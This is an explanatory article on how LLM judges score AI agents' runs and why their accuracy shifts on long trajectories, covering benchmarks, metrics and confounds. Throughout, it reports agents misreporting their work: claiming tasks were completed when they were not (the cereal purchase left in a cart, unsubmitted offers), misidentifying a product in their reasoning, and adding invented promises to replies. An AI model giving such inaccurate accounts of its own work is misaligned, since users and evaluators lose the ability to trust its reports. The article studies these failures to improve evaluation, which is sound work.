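# How the length of an agent's run affects the accuracy of LLM judges

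## How an LLM judge evaluates an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Measuring how often an agent succeeds requires a verdict on each attempt. A program can check the attempts, but experts have to write a new one for every task, and human reviewers are slow and expensive. So developers often give the record of an attempt to a second language model, the judge, and ask it whether the agent did what the user wanted. They use the answers to publish success rates, rank agents, and choose attempts to train on.

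A method that works on a record of ten actions may not work on a record of several hundred, and agents now take on much bigger tasks than they used to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page on which an evaluation organisation tracks the size of task that agents can complete, has since May 2026 carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. (Those are hours of work for a human expert. Agents are typically several times faster, so the figure is not the duration of a run, but a job that fills an expert's day will usually leave a long record.)

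### From instruction to verdict

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 1,302 agent attempts for testing judges. In a simple example from the paper, a user asks the agent to find a listing for a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and post an offer as a comment.

A run is one attempt at this task, from the instruction to the last action. Each step in a run is one action together with the observation that follows it. The observation is whatever the software captures of the page, typically a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels. A good run might take five steps, in which the agent searches for the phone, opens the right listing, clicks the comment field, types the offer and presses the submit button.

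The trajectory is the record of the run. Lù and colleagues write it as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ

Here o is an observation, r is the reasoning text the agent's model produced before acting, and a is the action. The five-step run contains six observations, counting the page the agent started from. If the agent ends with a message to the user, the trajectory includes that message too.

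Software then turns the trajectory into a prompt for the judge. In the simplest judge that Lù and colleagues tested, the prompt contains the user's goal, the page address and the agent's action and reasoning for every step, and the last accessibility tree or screenshot. The judge writes out some reasoning and answers four questions between fixed tags: whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, how close to optimal the run was, and whether the agent went round in a loop. A script takes the first answer, "successful" or "unsuccessful", as the verdict.

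Researchers check the judge's verdict against a gold label, a reference verdict from human experts or a program. Six experts labelled the runs in AgentRewardBench by looking at the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and they opened the site when the screenshots were not enough. When a second annotator relabelled one agent's runs on one of the benchmarks, the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a similar test set for agents that operate computers and phones, three people labelled each run independently. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. So some of a judge's apparent errors will be on runs that careful people also disagree about.

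Programs produce cleaner gold labels, but not always more accurate ones. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city may answer in a full sentence that names Acadia National Park, and a program that requires an exact match on the park's name will mark the answer wrong. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own programs accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts had labeled successful.

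### What the judge gets to read

Suppose the agent types its offer for the Pixel phone, never presses submit, and tells the user that the offer is posted. This is a false success, which is a failed run whose agent claims to have completed the task. Lù and colleagues describe a real one, in which a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Whether a judge can catch the unsubmitted offer depends a good deal on which parts of the trajectory it receives.

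The smallest input a judge can receive is the agent's final answer alone. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and gave one judge only the customer's request and the agent's last reply. A judge with only this input would read that the offer is up but could not check the claim.

Adding the action log and the final screen helps. The judge from Lù and colleagues uses both, as does AER, an older design they re-implemented. In AER, a second model can describe the final screen in words. The log of the Pixel run contains no click on the submit button, and the last screenshot shows the offer still in the text box. But if the agent had returned to the home page before finishing, the last screenshot would not show the unsent offer.

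Sun and colleagues give their judges a little more of the run, with the last five screenshots and the reasoning and action text of every step. On the five-step Pixel run, that is nearly everything. On a run of 100 steps, the judge still gets all the text but only the last 5% of the screenshots. On two web benchmarks, *FocusMem* (2026) gives the judge only the final answer and the last five screenshots.

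Another option is to select screenshots by content. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced a judge called WebJudge that works in three stages:

1. A model lists the key points of the task (a Pixel phone, an offer, posted as a comment).
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5.
3. It gives a verdict from the key points, the screenshots that scored above a threshold, and the list of actions.

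*FocusMem* describes a set-up with a threshold of 3 and a maximum of fifty screenshots. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because some agents do not produce one, and because Xue and colleagues found that these answers often contain invented claims that mislead the judge.

A judge can also work from a summary. In NNetNav, another design that Lù and colleagues tested, one model describes what changed between each observation and the next. A second model reads those descriptions and rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. For the unsent offer, the summary should mention that text appeared in the comment box and that no new comment appeared on the page. The second model has no access to anything the first model leaves out.

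Mohammadi sends the whole record to a second judge, which poses no difficulty with scripted runs of about six steps. But screenshots are large, and Xue and colleagues object that sending all of them can exceed the context window, the maximum amount of input a model accepts at once.

All of these are direct judges, which receive a fixed version of the trajectory. An agentic judge instead uses tools to search the trajectory or inspect the environment before it decides. It could in principle open the Pixel listing and look for the comment. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses a version of this for search tasks, in which one tool extracts claims and links from the agent's answer and another checks the claims against the linked pages.

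The choice matters even when the underlying model stays the same. *WebRetriever* (2026) lists results for GPT-4o judging runs on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark Xue and colleagues built. Its average agreement with humans is 66.9% under one judging method and 84.7% under WebJudge. The methods differ in their instructions as well as their inputs, so the gap can't be attributed to input format alone.

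### What the verdict is about

A judge can assess the outcome of a run or the process that led to it. Mohammadi's support desk shows how these come apart. The agent refunds the correct amount but skips the eligibility check that the rules require. The money ends up where it should, and the reply to the customer is word for word the reply from a correct run. An outcome verdict is "success" and a process verdict is "fault", and both are right. (The outcome is also not the same thing as the final reply. If the agent refunds the wrong amount and states the right one, the outcome is bad and the reply looks fine.)

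Most verdicts that count toward success rates concern the outcome. Sun and colleagues instruct the judge not to fail a run for detours, retries or loops if the agent reaches the correct result in the end. The judge rates efficiency separately, and only for successful runs. It still has to look at the steps, however, because the same prompt requires it to fail an agent that gives a correct answer from memory without confirming it in the environment.

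The methods described so far give one verdict per run. Another method, which *BabelJudge* (2026) calls the standard approach, is to show the judge two trajectories and ask which is better. Such comparisons can rank agents, but they cannot give a success rate, because one run wins even when both failed. They do make some biases easy to test for. *BabelJudge* adds padding (extra steps that do not advance the task) to a copy of a correct trajectory and counts how often the judge prefers the padded copy to the original. Verbosity bias is also usually defined for pairs, as a preference for the longer of two outputs when the extra length adds no quality.

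### Scoring the judge

Take an invented set of 100 runs, of which 40 truly succeeded according to the gold labels.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Truly failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the judge accepts, here 34/40, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it rejects, here 45/60, or 0.75. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes these as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) and Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0), where Y is the gold label and Ŷ is the verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure). Sun and colleagues call them success recall and fail recall. Mohammadi treats a fault as the positive case, so "sensitivity" there means the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, which corresponds to specificity here.

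Precision is the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded, which here is 34/49, or 0.69. Lù and colleagues make it their main measure because developers often train on the runs that a judge accepts, and lower precision means more of those runs are failures.

The judge in the table has a plain accuracy of 79/100, but plain accuracy can be very misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. On a set with 30% successes, a judge that rejects every run without reading it scores 70%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, gives that judge 50% and the judge in the table 80%.

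Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The gold labels mark 40% of the runs as successes and the judge marks 49%. Two sets of labels assigned at random at those rates would agree on 0.40 × 0.49 + 0.60 × 0.51 = 0.502 of the runs. Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.79 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.58. Researchers also compute kappa between two judges, but a high value may then only mean that both make the same mistakes.

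These measures respond differently when the share of successful runs changes, and that share nearly always changes with run length. If only 20 of the 100 runs succeed, a judge with the same sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.75) as before accepts 17 successes and 20 failures. Precision drops from 0.69 to 0.46 and kappa from 0.58 to 0.45, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.80. Sun and colleagues report that failed runs in OSReward are markedly longer than successful ones. A group of long runs will therefore tend to contain a larger share of failures, so a judge's precision can fall there even if the judge is no worse at reading trajectories.

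Published error rates also depend on which runs are in the denominator. *StructAgent* (2026) checks its judge on 150 runs and finds 7 wrongly accepted and 14 wrongly rejected, which it reports as 4.7% and 9.3% of all runs. The first figure would be higher as a share of the failed runs alone. The two kinds of error also partly cancel in the success rate, which is only 4.7 points too low even though 14% of the verdicts are wrong.

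Using a single sensitivity and a single specificity for a judge assumes that it is equally accurate on every kind of run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) drops this assumption and writes sensitivity and specificity as functions s(x) and t(x), where x stands for features of the run such as its length, the type of task and the number of tool calls. The effect of length on a judge's accuracy is then the change in s(x) and t(x) as length varies, with the other features held fixed as far as the data allow.

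### Four meanings of "length"

The most natural measure of a run's length is the number of steps the agent took, and "run length" means this unless stated otherwise. It differs from the length of the task, which Xue and colleagues measure by the number of steps a human annotator needed (five or fewer is easy, eleven or more is hard). An agent that gets lost can take forty steps on a five-step task.

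Models process input as tokens, which are short pieces of text or image, and how the number of tokens a judge reads grows with the run depends on the input format. A judge that gets only the final answer may read the same few dozen tokens whether the run took 5 steps or 500. If a judge gets the last five screenshots and the full text history, the image input levels off but the text input keeps growing. WebJudge limits the number of screenshots in its last stage, but it has to score every screenshot first, so the total number of tokens it processes grows with the run, even though the input to its final verdict doesn't have to.

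Length can also refer to the final answer. The Pixel task hardly needs one, while a research task may call for several pages. An agent can write pages after three steps or one line after three hundred. Findings about chatbot judges and long answers concern this kind of length, and extending them to the number of steps would require separate evidence.

The last is length relative to the step budget, the maximum number of steps before the software cuts the run off. When Sun and colleagues collected runs, web agents had 15 actions by default and up to 30 for harder tasks, while Windows agents had 50 or 100. Step 15 can therefore be the end of a web run but an early stage of a Windows run. A run that hits its budget often stops mid-task, with no closing message and a last screen that doesn't show whether the task succeeded. This may make the run harder to judge, regardless of how much there is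 to read. Studies do not always separate the effect of hitting the budget from the effect of length. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which the longest third of runs is labelled "long or capped", and they warn that its figures do not show that length alone causes the judges' errors.

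## Judge accuracy on short and long runs

In two sets of results, judges do worse on long runs than on short ones, but they make opposite mistakes. On web tasks from AgentRewardBench, they reject a far larger share of the successful runs when the runs are long. On desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, they accept a larger share of the failed ones. Neither comparison controls for any of the many other differences between long and short runs.

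### Web runs: more rejected successes

Lù and colleagues collected the AgentRewardBench runs from four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five public benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted shopping sites, forums and similar websites, AssistantBench uses the live web, and WorkArena and WorkArena++ use the business software ServiceNow. Lù and colleagues used 196 of the 1,302 runs for development and the other 1,106 for testing.

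Based on the published success rates, the agents succeeded in about 295 of the 1,106 test runs, or 27%. The GPT-4o judge that read the last accessibility tree accepted 83.1% of those successes. Its precision was 69.8%, which implies that it rejected about 87% of the failures.

The breakdown by length comes from a later analysis of the same public verdicts. Ameur and colleagues quote it but did not rerun it. It groups the runs into thirds by length and gives these sensitivities:

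| Judge | Shortest third | Longest or capped third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

On the shortest runs, the GPT-4o judge misses about one real success in nine. On the longest, it misses almost two in three.

The long group probably contains few real successes. The three figures in the right-hand column match judges accepting 8, 16 and 21 of 44 successes. If all three judges scored the same runs, 44 is the smallest number of successes that fits, and the next is 88. With 44 successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and about 0.10 to 0.32 for AER. The estimates are therefore imprecise, but chance in the selection of runs can't explain a fall from above 0.8.

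The three rows are also not independent confirmations, because Lù and colleagues built their version of AER on GPT-4o too. Ameur and colleagues report that the judges tend to make errors on the same runs, even among runs with the same outcome and similar length. So when one judge rejects a long successful run, the others will often reject it too.

The figures cover only sensitivity, so they don't show how many long failures the judges accepted. They also cover only the shortest and longest thirds of runs, so it is unclear whether sensitivity declines steadily with length or drops only in the longest third because that group includes the runs that hit their step budget.

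### Desktop runs: more accepted failures

OSReward, the test set from Sun and colleagues, is newer and covers more kinds of software. It contains 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. Annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions after exploring the software, and other annotators cut the list to about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks. Mobile runs take about a dozen steps, while desktop runs can reach a hundred.

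Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges with one fixed prompt. Accuracy ranged from 69.4% for Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, to 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across all the judges, accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by three to one, though the ratio was closer to two to one for the strongest judges. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run that had stopped short of the goal.

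Sun and colleagues state that length itself makes a run harder to verify, but their breakdown by length uses a different set of runs, taken from OSWorld, a public collection of desktop tasks, each with a program that checks the result. They pooled the verdicts of eight judges and compared them with the programs' verdicts. Past 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and what they call the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37.

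Sun and colleagues give the judges' "false-positive rate" as 0.20 on short runs and 0.37 on long runs. These figures are very probably the share of all runs that were failures the judges accepted, rather than the share of failed runs they accepted, which is the normal definition (one minus specificity). The judges were wrong on 24% of the short runs and 43% of the long runs, and Sun and colleagues report that 88% of the errors on OSWorld were false positives. Multiplying gives false positives on about 21% of all short runs and 38% of all long runs, almost exactly the published rates. Under the normal definition, accepting 20% of the failed runs could produce errors on 20% of all runs only if every run had failed, and most of the OSWorld runs succeeded.

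Under this reading, wrongly accepted failures grew from 20% to 37% of runs, while wrongly rejected successes grew only from about 4% to about 6%. These figures don't show how specificity changed, because that also depends on how many of the long runs had failed.

### Why the errors differ

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the two measures cover different runs. Sensitivity concerns only runs that succeeded, and the increase in OSWorld only runs that failed. If long runs are harder for a judge to read, it could easily both reject more successes and accept more failures.

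But some of the conflict remains, because the judges in the OSWorld test probably still recognised most of the long successes, while the GPT-4o judges on AgentRewardBench did not. If wrongly rejected successes made up only 6% of the long OSWorld runs, a sensitivity as low as 0.36 would mean that only about 9% of those runs truly succeeded. That seems unlikely in a set where most runs succeeded.

The two comparisons differ in almost every part of their design:

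| | AgentRewardBench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Web | Desktop |
| Gold label | Human experts | The benchmark's own programs |
| Judges | Three, on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini | Eight, pooled |
| View of the screen | Last page only | Last five screenshots |
| Text | Actions and reasoning | Actions and reasoning |
| Long group | Longest third, with capped runs | More than 16 steps |
| Typical outcome | Failure | Success |

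The choice of model does not settle the direction of the errors. GPT-4o served as a judge on both AgentRewardBench and OSReward, and it behaved quite differently on the two:

| GPT-4o as judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench, last accessibility tree | 83.1% | about 87% |
| AgentRewardBench, last screenshot | 80.3% | about 86% |
| OSReward, last five screenshots | 96.8% | 69.0% |

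The same model accepted almost every success and nearly a third of the failures on OSReward, but was much stricter on AgentRewardBench, whether it received the page as text or as an image. Its behaviour on long runs may therefore depend on the set-up as well.

The judges' instructions are one possible reason. Sun and colleagues ask whether the agent "reasonably completed" the task and warn the judge that loops and detours do not by themselves mean failure. Lù and colleagues ask about loops and unnecessary actions in the same request as the success question. These extra questions can't be the main cause, because the AER judge gives only a verdict on success and its sensitivity fell the furthest of the three. They could still make the judge more likely to mark a long, messy success as a failure than a short one, since it has to consider what went wrong while deciding whether the run succeeded.

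A better explanation is that many of the runs were easy to judge. Lù and colleagues' scores imply that experts found a repetition cycle, in which the agent loops without making progress, in about 53% of the test runs. An agent that clicks a disabled button fifteen times has nearly always failed, and a judge can see this from the action log alone. A judge that rejects such runs will usually be right, but it will wrongly reject the few in which the agent looped for a while and then succeeded. Sun and colleagues also found this kind of error. The judge rejected some successful runs because it mistook detours or redundant steps for failure, and others because the agent took an unexpected route to the goal.

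Failures by more capable agents may look different. Sun and colleagues describe many of their hardest cases as runs that end with the agent saying it completed a task when it hadn't. A judge that relies on the agent's account will accept these. On long runs, judges would then reject successes when the agents are weak and visibly stuck, and accept failures when the agents are competent but wrong about the result. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of numbers.

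The AgentRewardBench figures are a limited guide to current judges because they come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On OSReward, GPT-4o scored 81.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.7%. Most of the difference came from failed runs, of which GPT-4o caught 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88.9%. A newer judge may still lose accuracy on long runs, but there is no reason to expect the same fall from 0.88 to 0.36.

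### How the mix of outcomes distorts the comparison

Long runs fail more often than short ones, and this difference can hide a real decline in judge accuracy or create the appearance of one.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 short runs and 10 of 100 long runs succeeded. The sensitivities below are close to those of the GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench. The specificities are made up, with the judge slightly stricter on the long runs.

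| | 100 short runs | 100 long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 60 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Successes accepted | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Failures accepted | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Failures rejected | 34.0 | 85.5 |
| Accuracy | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| Precision | 89.8% | 44.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 86.5% | 65.5% |

Accuracy is the number of correct verdicts per 100 runs, which is 52.8 + 34.0 = 86.8 for the short runs and 3.6 + 85.5 = 89.1 for the long ones. It is higher for the long runs because 90 of every 100 are failures, and the judge correctly rejects nearly all of them. However, the judge misses almost two-thirds of the long successes, and more than half of the long runs it accepts are failures.

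A similar pattern appears in real data. WorkArena consists of basic tasks in ServiceNow, and WorkArena++ combines several such sub-tasks into one job. The precision, recall and success rates from Lù and colleagues are detailed enough to reconstruct the full results of the GPT-4o judge on both:

| GPT-4o judge, last accessibility tree | WorkArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 64 | 348 |
| Truly successful | 37 | 52 |
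| Sensitivity | 94.6% | 55.8% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| Precision | 94.6% | 63.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 93.6% | 75.0% |

The judge rejects failures as reliably on WorkArena++ as on WorkArena, and its accuracy drops by only five points, but its sensitivity drops by almost 39 points. Its precision also falls, because it accepts a smaller share of the real successes and there are many more failures it could accept by mistake.

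The OSWorld result could be an example of the opposite distortion, in which a judge seems to get much worse but has hardly changed. Sun and colleagues give accuracy by length but not the share of successes in each group, so the shares used here are invented. Suppose that 70 of every 100 short runs and 45 of every 100 long runs succeeded. To match the published error rates, the judges accept 20 of the 30 short failures and 37 of the 55 long ones, so specificity is 33% in both groups. They also reject 4 of the 70 short successes and 6 of the 45 long ones, so sensitivity falls from 94% to 87%. Balanced accuracy falls by only four points, from 64% to 60%, while plain accuracy falls by the full 19 points. A lenient judge makes most of its errors on failures, so a group with more failures will contain more errors.

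If we instead assume that 55 of every 100 runs succeeded in both groups, the judges accept 20 of the 45 failed short runs and 37 of the 45 failed long runs, so specificity falls from 56% to 18%. The published figures are consistent with both assumptions.

The AgentRewardBench figures are second-hand, but they are the stronger evidence because adding failures to a group does not change a judge's sensitivity. If the analysis is right, the judges were much worse at recognising successes in the longest third of runs. It would still be unclear whether the length of the runs made them worse.

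### Whether length is the cause

#### Harder tasks

Long runs tend to come from hard tasks, and hard tasks may be difficult to judge at any length. *AgentJudgeBench* tests this more directly. It contains 3,808 workflow instances at three levels of difficulty, in which some tool calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Six judges, ranging from a 20-billion-parameter model to the strongest commercial models, assessed the work of five models.

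The judges' agreement with the reference fell at each step up in difficulty, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when they didn't have the correct answer to compare against. On the hardest tasks without the answer, all six judges scored between 77% and 82%, regardless of their size. This suggests that on hard tasks a judge often cannot determine what a correct result would look like. But having the answer lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

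Task difficulty could lead judges to make more errors on long runs even if length had no effect of its own. *AgentJudgeBench* does not rule out an effect of length, since harder workflows may also involve more tool calls. It also reports agreement, which depends on the mix of correct and incorrect results.

In AgentRewardBench, every LLM judge except NNetNav has its lowest sensitivity on WorkArena++, the benchmark with the multi-part jobs. For AER with screenshots, sensitivity is 73.0% on WorkArena and 30.8% on WorkArena++. If the longest third consists mostly of WorkArena++ runs, then a good part of the fall in sensitivity on longer runs is due to differences between benchmarks.

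It can't be all of it, however. Suppose that a judge's sensitivity on each benchmark were the same for short and long runs. Then its sensitivity on any group of runs would be an average of its five benchmark figures, and it could never be lower than the worst of them. In fact all three judges are below their worst benchmark in the longest third:

| Judge | Worst benchmark | Longest or capped third |
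|---|---|---|
| AER | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.4% | 47.7% |

(Lù and colleagues tested two versions of each judge, and the middle column gives the lower of the two.) With around 50 successes in each comparison, chance could account for some of the difference, though the gaps all have the same sign. Unless chance explains the gaps entirely, something that varies within a benchmark must also contribute to them. It could be length, but it could also be difficulty, since some WorkArena++ tasks are harder than others.

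#### Weaker agents

Long runs are also more likely to come from weak agents. In *WORLDBENCH*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents on 1,600 everyday office tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and sending an email about it, with a limit of 30 steps per task. On tasks whose goals they met, the strongest agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, took 8.7 steps on average, and the weakest, built on EuroLLM-9B, took 19.5. The strongest reached the step limit on 10% of tasks and the weakest on 58%.

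The tasks were short, with reference solutions of only two to five steps in Ranaldi and colleagues' breakdown by task length. EuroLLM-9B's 19.5 steps therefore mostly reflect its own detours and mistakes. Longer tasks were also harder, and the strongest agent's success rate fell from 60.6% on two-step tasks to 35.1% on five-step tasks. To count as a success, a run also had to leave all unrelated files unchanged. Sorting runs like these by length therefore groups the weaker agents, the harder tasks and the failures at the long end.

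Many of the long runs in AgentRewardBench also seem to be long because the agent got stuck. The scores from Lù and colleagues imply that experts marked a repetition cycle in about 34% of WorkArena runs and 78% of WorkArena++ runs. A 40-step run in which every step was necessary might be no harder to judge than a 10-step run, but comparing runs by length alone can't test this.

#### Step budgets and platforms

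Another difficulty is that the longest third of runs in the AgentRewardBench analysis includes capped runs. If an agent had already reached the goal and was still checking its work when time ran out, experts might count the run as a success while the judge marks it as a failure because it looks unfinished. A few such cases would noticeably lower sensitivity in a group with about 44 successes.

In OSReward, the phone runs are short and the desktop runs are long. On a set of 284 especially hard runs, Sun and colleagues found that the judges did best on phones and worst on Windows. Length might explain this, but desktop programs also have crowded screens, and the result of a task is often in a file that no screenshot shows. The same problem may affect OSWorld, where errors were concentrated in long runs and in applications where the result is hard to verify.

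#### Errors in the gold labels

A judge can also appear less accurate on longer runs because the labels for those runs contain more errors. This matters most for OSWorld, where programs supplied the labels. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these programs make mistakes and that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the published figures.

The benchmarks' own programs may make more mistakes on complicated tasks. On WorkArena, the program accepted 34 of the 37 runs that experts considered successful, but on WorkArena++ it accepted only 20 of 52. If a judge always agreed with the experts but was scored against the program, it would seem to accept 3 failures in 64 runs (4.7%) on WorkArena and 32 in 348 (9.2%) on WorkArena++. Its apparent accuracy would drop from 95% to 90% even though it made no mistakes. OSWorld has different programs, so these numbers don't apply to it,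 but some of the failures that judges accepted on its long runs may be successes that a program wrongly rejected.

Errors in expert labels can make a judge's measured sensitivity too low, especially when real successes are rare, because failures mislabeled as successes then make up a large part of the "successful" group. In the invented example, 10 of the 100 long runs are real successes. If experts mark 3% of the 90 failures as successes, the group has 12.7 apparent successes, of which 2.7 are failures. A judge with a true sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.95 would accept 8.8 of the real successes and about 0.1 of the mislabeled failures, for a measured sensitivity of 0.70. The same error rate on the short runs would lower the measured sensitivity only from 0.88 to about 0.87.

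So label errors could explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it. The experts would have to mislabel about 19% of the failures to bring the measured sensitivity down to 0.36 in this example. The two annotators in Lù and colleagues' agreement check disagreed on fewer than 11% of the runs overall. Labels on long runs may be less reliable than that average, but to lower sensitivity that far they would have to be much less reliable, with nearly all the errors in one direction.

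#### What it would take to isolate length

The obvious remedy is to compare long and short runs that match on everything else, but this requires far more labelled runs than most studies have. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 combinations of length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 1,200 labels, slightly more than the AgentRewardBench test set has, 42% of a new agent's runs fell into a combination with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, only about 80% did. Long successes are the scarcest kind of run, so the comparison is weakest for long runs, where it is needed.

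Matching runs by task would be more efficient. Up to four agents attempted each task in AgentRewardBench, so some tasks must have two successful runs of quite different lengths. Comparing the judge's verdicts on these pairs would hold the task and outcome fixed. However, the test set has only about 295 successes, so there can't be many pairs, and the longer run would usually be messier. Failures are much more common, so the same method could show more reliably whether judges accept long failures more often than short ones.

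An experimenter could also lengthen a successful run artificially by inserting harmless steps before the end, such as opening and closing a menu, and ask the judge for a verdict on each version. Any change in the verdict would then be due to the added steps. *BabelJudge* makes padded copies of this kind, but it asks the judge to choose between the copy and the original, which measures preference rather than accuracy. The experimenter would also have to test both useful and pointless steps. If verdicts changed after twenty pointless clicks but not after twenty useful steps, the judge would be reacting to the agent's apparent confusion rather than to the length of the record.

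## When the judge is shown too little evidence

A fixed number of final screenshots covers a smaller share of a longer run. The last five cover about half of a 10-step run but only about a twentieth of a 100-step run.

How much this matters depends on the task. If the agent was asked to post a comment under a listing, the comment will probably still be on the page at the end. But long tasks often have several results. Suppose an agent has to update a spreadsheet, email it to a colleague, book a room and enter the meeting in a calendar, and spends 25 steps on each. The last five screenshots will show the calendar entry, but not the other three results unless the agent went back to check them.

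On a long run, a judge that also receives the full text has to rely more on the agent's account of its work and less on what was on the screen.

### How evidence goes missing

Some evidence never enters the trajectory. If an agent edits a document from the command line, the trajectory may not include a screenshot of the finished file. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that when the record doesn't capture such effects, a judge that can't look any further has to rely on its prior expectations, and may reject a valid approach because it is unfamiliar. Sending the judge the whole trajectory would not fix this. Human annotators can sometimes look outside the trajectory, as the experts on AgentRewardBench did when they opened the site itself, so a gold label may depend on evidence that no judge could have received.

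Other evidence is in the trajectory, but the software leaves it out of the judge's prompt. In one example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the requested item. The judge accepted the claim. A screenshot of the product list would have shown the mistake.

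This kind of loss should get worse as runs get longer. Sun and colleagues describe judges accepting runs in which something went wrong midway but didn't show in the last screens or the agent's closing text. The annotators had read every screenshot, so they could catch these errors. The judges must also fail an agent that answers from memory. If the agent looked up a price at step 10 of a 60-step run, the last five screenshots don't include that page, so the judge has to infer from the text whether the agent saw it.

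The judge can also lose evidence when software truncates its prompt to fit the model's context window. Based on the token totals, Mohammadi's support-desk runs used roughly 70 tokens per step, so the 8,192-token window would hold about 100 steps. A web run would fill it far sooner, because a single accessibility tree can take up thousands of tokens. Removing the oldest steps hides early mistakes, while removing the newest hides the final state, which is usually worse for a verdict on the outcome.

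Truncation is easy to miss in published results because a judge can return a normal-looking verdict after seeing only half a run. An outright refusal is easier to notice. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of screenshots, the results for some judges stopped before the maximum number because the model rejected the input or scored too few runs.

### A test with known faults

In real runs, it is often unclear which piece of evidence a judge needed. Mohammadi avoids this problem by inserting faults into scripted runs. The script handles each refund request correctly in six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then makes one change to the script and replays it, so that the tools' responses match the altered actions.

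The test set has 400 runs, of which 100 are clean and 300 contain one of six faults, with 50 runs for each:

- The agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.
- It requests the policy for an invented product.
- It issues a refund without checking eligibility.
- It refunds the full price when it should have deducted a restocking fee.
- It stops before resolving the case and sends a holding message.
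- It adds an invented promise to its reply.

The first four faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that reads only the request and the reply therefore gets the same input for the faulty run as for the clean run it came from. A judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. Without a comparison to the clean runs, the judge would appear to catch a fair share of hidden errors.

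Mohammadi corrects for this with paired discrimination, written Δ:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

For the repeated order lookup, the judge flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of the 50 clean originals, so Δ = 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. For the invented promises, which do appear in the reply, it flagged 25 faulty runs and 17 originals, so Δ = 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16. Most of that 0.50 is because the judge flags about a third of runs whether or not they contain the fault.

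| Fault | Faulty runs flagged, reply-only judge | Clean originals flagged, reply-only judge | Δ, reply-only judge | Δ, judge that checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated order lookup | 34% | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Invented promise | 50% | 34% | +0.16 | +0.18 |
| Stopped early | 100% | 34% | +0.66 | +0.96 |

The higher detection rates come from the judge's tendency to flag refunds. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Two of the hidden faults occur only in refund cases, and the judge flagged runs with those faults 74% and 76% of the time. When Mohammadi reran the prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the range of detection rates for the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%,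 and Δ was still zero.

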